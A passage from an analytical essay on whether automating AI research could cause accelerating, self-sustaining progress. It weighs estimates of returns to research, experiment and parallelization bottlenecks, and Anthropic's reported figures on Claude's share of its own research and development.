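| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In practice r would have to fall below 1 before then, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

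Growth can be fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling also takes a month, growth reaches a singularity in under three months.

This threshold is a phase boundary in the returns to research, r, rather than a critical number of tools or researchers. A single AI researcher is enough to start the acceleration if r = 1.71, but a billion are not enough if r = 0.63.

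A critical size returns, however, if AI does only part of the research. Suppose that a constant number of people work alongside AI researchers who can do the same jobs, and that AI supplies a share s of the total research input. A 1% rise in A then raises R by only s%, so growth accelerates when λs is larger than β, or:

s > 1/r

If r = 2, AI has to supply more than half of the research input for progress to be self-sustaining, and if r = 1.2, more than 83%. If r is 1 or less, no share is large enough. Similarly, random catalytic sets have a critical size only if the rule density is high enough.

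### The case for returns above one

Eth and Davidson, whose report the research organisation Forethought published, think it fairly likely that r will be high enough for an explosion when AI can first do all AI research. They expect an immediate jump in research effort at that point, since the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, for which they collect these central estimates:

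| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but the last of these figures come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, it compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson calculated the figure for algorithms in general by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They warn that the result is very rough.

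These fields don't include language modelling, but Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that puts r for language models at least as high as for image recognition. They raise their estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power, and the AI researchers in their scenario would not.

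Each of these adjustments is about large enough to change the result from an explosion to a slowdown, and they are mostly based on judgement. The final range is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale. It is good evidence that an explosion is possible, but weak evidence that one is more likely than not.

However, a value above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for transistors, 0.2, corresponds to an r of 5 if λ is 1, and Eth and Davidson cite a similar figure for AI chips. For the whole economy, a β of 3 gives an r of about 0.3. Chips have improved for decades without progress becoming explosive because people did most of the research, so better chips did not supply the researchers for the next generation.

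More recent data allow a different estimate of r for language models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that when efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r equals the first rate divided by the second. Research input includes both people and computing power, each weighted by its share of spending. In the figures they collect, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, the total supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

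If staff grew 2.5-fold and we give computing power the other two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about threefold a year. The value of r then depends on which estimate of efficiency we use:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | all methods | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | all methods | 2.1 |

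The two estimates that cover all methods are the most relevant, because post-training has contributed much of the recent progress. Both values of r are above 1, but one is nearly twice the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into most models since 2024, which makes recent efficiency gains hard to estimate.

### Experiments and training runs

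Automated researchers would need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a larger number of automated researchers may have to wait to use them.

The effect on the threshold could be large. Suppose researchers count for a third of research input and experiments for two-thirds, as in the calculation above. If efficiency gains multiply the researchers but not the experiments, R rises only as A^(1/3), and an explosion requires r to be above 3. If they also reduce the resources each experiment needs at the same rate, both inputs rise in proportion to A, and r only has to be above 1.

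Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would let researchers run experiments with less computing power. If a model of GPT-3's size could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. But this helps only if experiments of that size remain informative. Some new methods may show a benefit only in the largest models, which would be larger than before.

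Some evidence supports this concern. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Part of the past gain may therefore have come from the increase in scale, which would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. An efficiency gain of 1.5-fold a year would give an r of about 0.4 in the calculation above.

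Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can often predict large results from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find errors before running experiments, stop unpromising experiments early, and concentrate on prompts and supporting software, which take little computing power to test. Eth and Davidson accept that such workarounds could still lower r substantially. A study of how easily researchers can replace experimental computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, was inconclusive.

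Training also takes time, often several months for the most powerful systems. If each generation of AI can produce only a somewhat better one, and training always takes two months, progress can't accelerate indefinitely. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could train a model using ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

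If the first training run took two months and each later run was 20% shorter, infinitely many runs would fit into ten months, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, each generation would have to improve efficiency enough to allow both a better model and a shorter run, which is harder if r is only just above 1.

### Too many researchers at once

A million AI researchers might also be slowed by work that has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to design, build and test improvements, and each round depends on the results of the last.

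Standard models partly allow for this by setting λ below 1. But they still assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, so a large enough team could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any one time. He uses the term parallelization technology for things that raise this ceiling, such as accurate simulators, faster chips and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

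Suppose that the ceiling rises as A^p while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If p is below 1, the ceiling eventually takes over, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λp−β). It then rises only if r × p is above 1. With r = 1.5 and λ = 1, there are three possibilities:

| How fast the ceiling rises | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
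| p = 1 or more | 79% | full explosion |
| p = 0.8 | 91% | slower explosion |
| p = 0.67 | 100% | exponential growth |

These match the three cases Trammell describes. (With an even lower p, growth would slow down.) If r is below 1, there is no explosion in his model either. If r is above 1, the estimates of r that others have collected aren't enough to determine whether growth would explode. That also requires an estimate of p, which he says researchers have barely studied.

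He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Suyama and Sato's circuit experiment was a simple version of this, in which eight agents invented less than eight times as fast as one. A full test would also have to measure how much improvements in coordination software help, since p depends on how the ceiling moves, not on where it is now.

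Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share every result, so replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. They could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. Eth and Davidson mention that AI could also think faster, perhaps doing a month's thinking in a day. That would shorten the time spent thinking, but not the time spent waiting for experiments.

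### Tasks that stay slow

Before AI can do all research, it will do some tasks very well and others badly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much this would speed up research overall on a constant budget. (He is not the Charles Jones whose model of recipes appears earlier.) In his main example, a third of research spending goes to machines, which include microscopes as well as computers. Overall progress depends on the harmonic mean of what researchers achieve at each task, so the slowest tasks matter most.

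If the machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing their third of the delay would speed up research 1.5-fold, and moving their third of the budget to the remaining tasks would speed it up 1.5-fold again. To go faster, AI would have to take over tasks that people do now:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
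|---|---|
| none | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |
| all | no limit |

The table assumes that every machine, including microscopes, becomes infinitely productive. If AI could improve only half of what machines do now and took over no human tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

The harmonic mean is a strong assumption, but Benjamin Jones has some evidence for it. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of fields of science and invention, and the typical field was close to a harmonic mean. They studied teams of people, though, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

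These ceilings are compatible with Eth and Davidson's argument, which assumes AI can do every research task. Benjamin Jones accepts that AI could multiply progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is largely software design, but its experiments also need chips and time. So the disagreement is mostly about whether experiments are a separate task that stays slow, or whether better software also reduces the chips and time they need.

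If AI can do the same research jobs as people, AI's share of research input rises as AI improves, and the feedback gets stronger. With the bottlenecks in his model, the feedback instead weakens unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. This is because a small gain in machine productivity speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending, and that share falls as machines improve. Data on companies' spending could help show which is happening, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for their own research.

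### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a single condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of people and chips stay the same:

r × (effect of AI's capabilities on research input) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in the second quantity for a 1% change in the first. The baseline calculation implies that for AI progress to become self-sustaining, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest an actual gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over a 17-point improvement like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, 9% per point compounds to a 4.3-fold gain in research productivity,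 while 15% would compound to almost 11-fold.

They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. This is the most direct estimate so far, but it depends on uncertain inputs. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and an r twice as high as assumed would roughly halve the required 15%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

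Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Let f be the left side of the condition. If people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − f) times the rate it would have without the feedback. The estimates of 9% and 15% put f at about 0.6, which makes progress 2.5 times as fast. At f = 0.8 it would be five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. As random catalytic sets approach their threshold, chains of inventions lengthen in the same way, so AI research should speed up noticeably well before it becomes self-sustaining.

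A self-sustaining acceleration might also be temporary. If two parts of an AI system use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, even making that part infinitely efficient would at most halve the computing power the system needs. Cunningham and colleagues expect these temporary accelerations in tasks where results are easy to check. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case the acceleration would have little effect on the wider economy.

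But progress could become self-sustaining even if software improvements alone are not enough. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better still. A company can benefit from this long before AI affects the growth of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues leave this feedback out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly, so their estimate may understate the total feedback.

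Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and each person produces eight times as much code. If this is right, each person writes about 1.6 times as much code without Claude as before, unless the company counts heavily edited code as Claude's.

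In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may not reliably identify who led a piece of work. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than of the progress, so it would overstate Claude's contribution if people kept the most important tasks.

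If the index did measure AI's share of research input, 26% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if r were above 3.8. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2, so AI would have to supply at least half of research input, and even supplying all of it might not be enough. The index's rapid rise therefore matters more than its current level, although the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate.

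Anthropic also reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a margin of error that includes a doubling. A few bottlenecks could explain why progress sped up so much less than code output, which rose eightfold. If coding used to take a little over half of the time and nothing else got faster, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole process about 1.9 times as fast.

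The speed-up that METR measured allows a rough check on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which is based on engineers' reports. If feedback caused all of the speed-up and the pace had already settled, a factor of 1.9 would put f at about 0.5, and METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would put it between 0.3 and 0.6. These values agree fairly well with the estimate. But the pace may not have settled, and a process with f above 1 would also pass through a 1.9-fold speed-up as it accelerated. If f is below 1 and stays constant, the pace should level off even as the models continue to improve.
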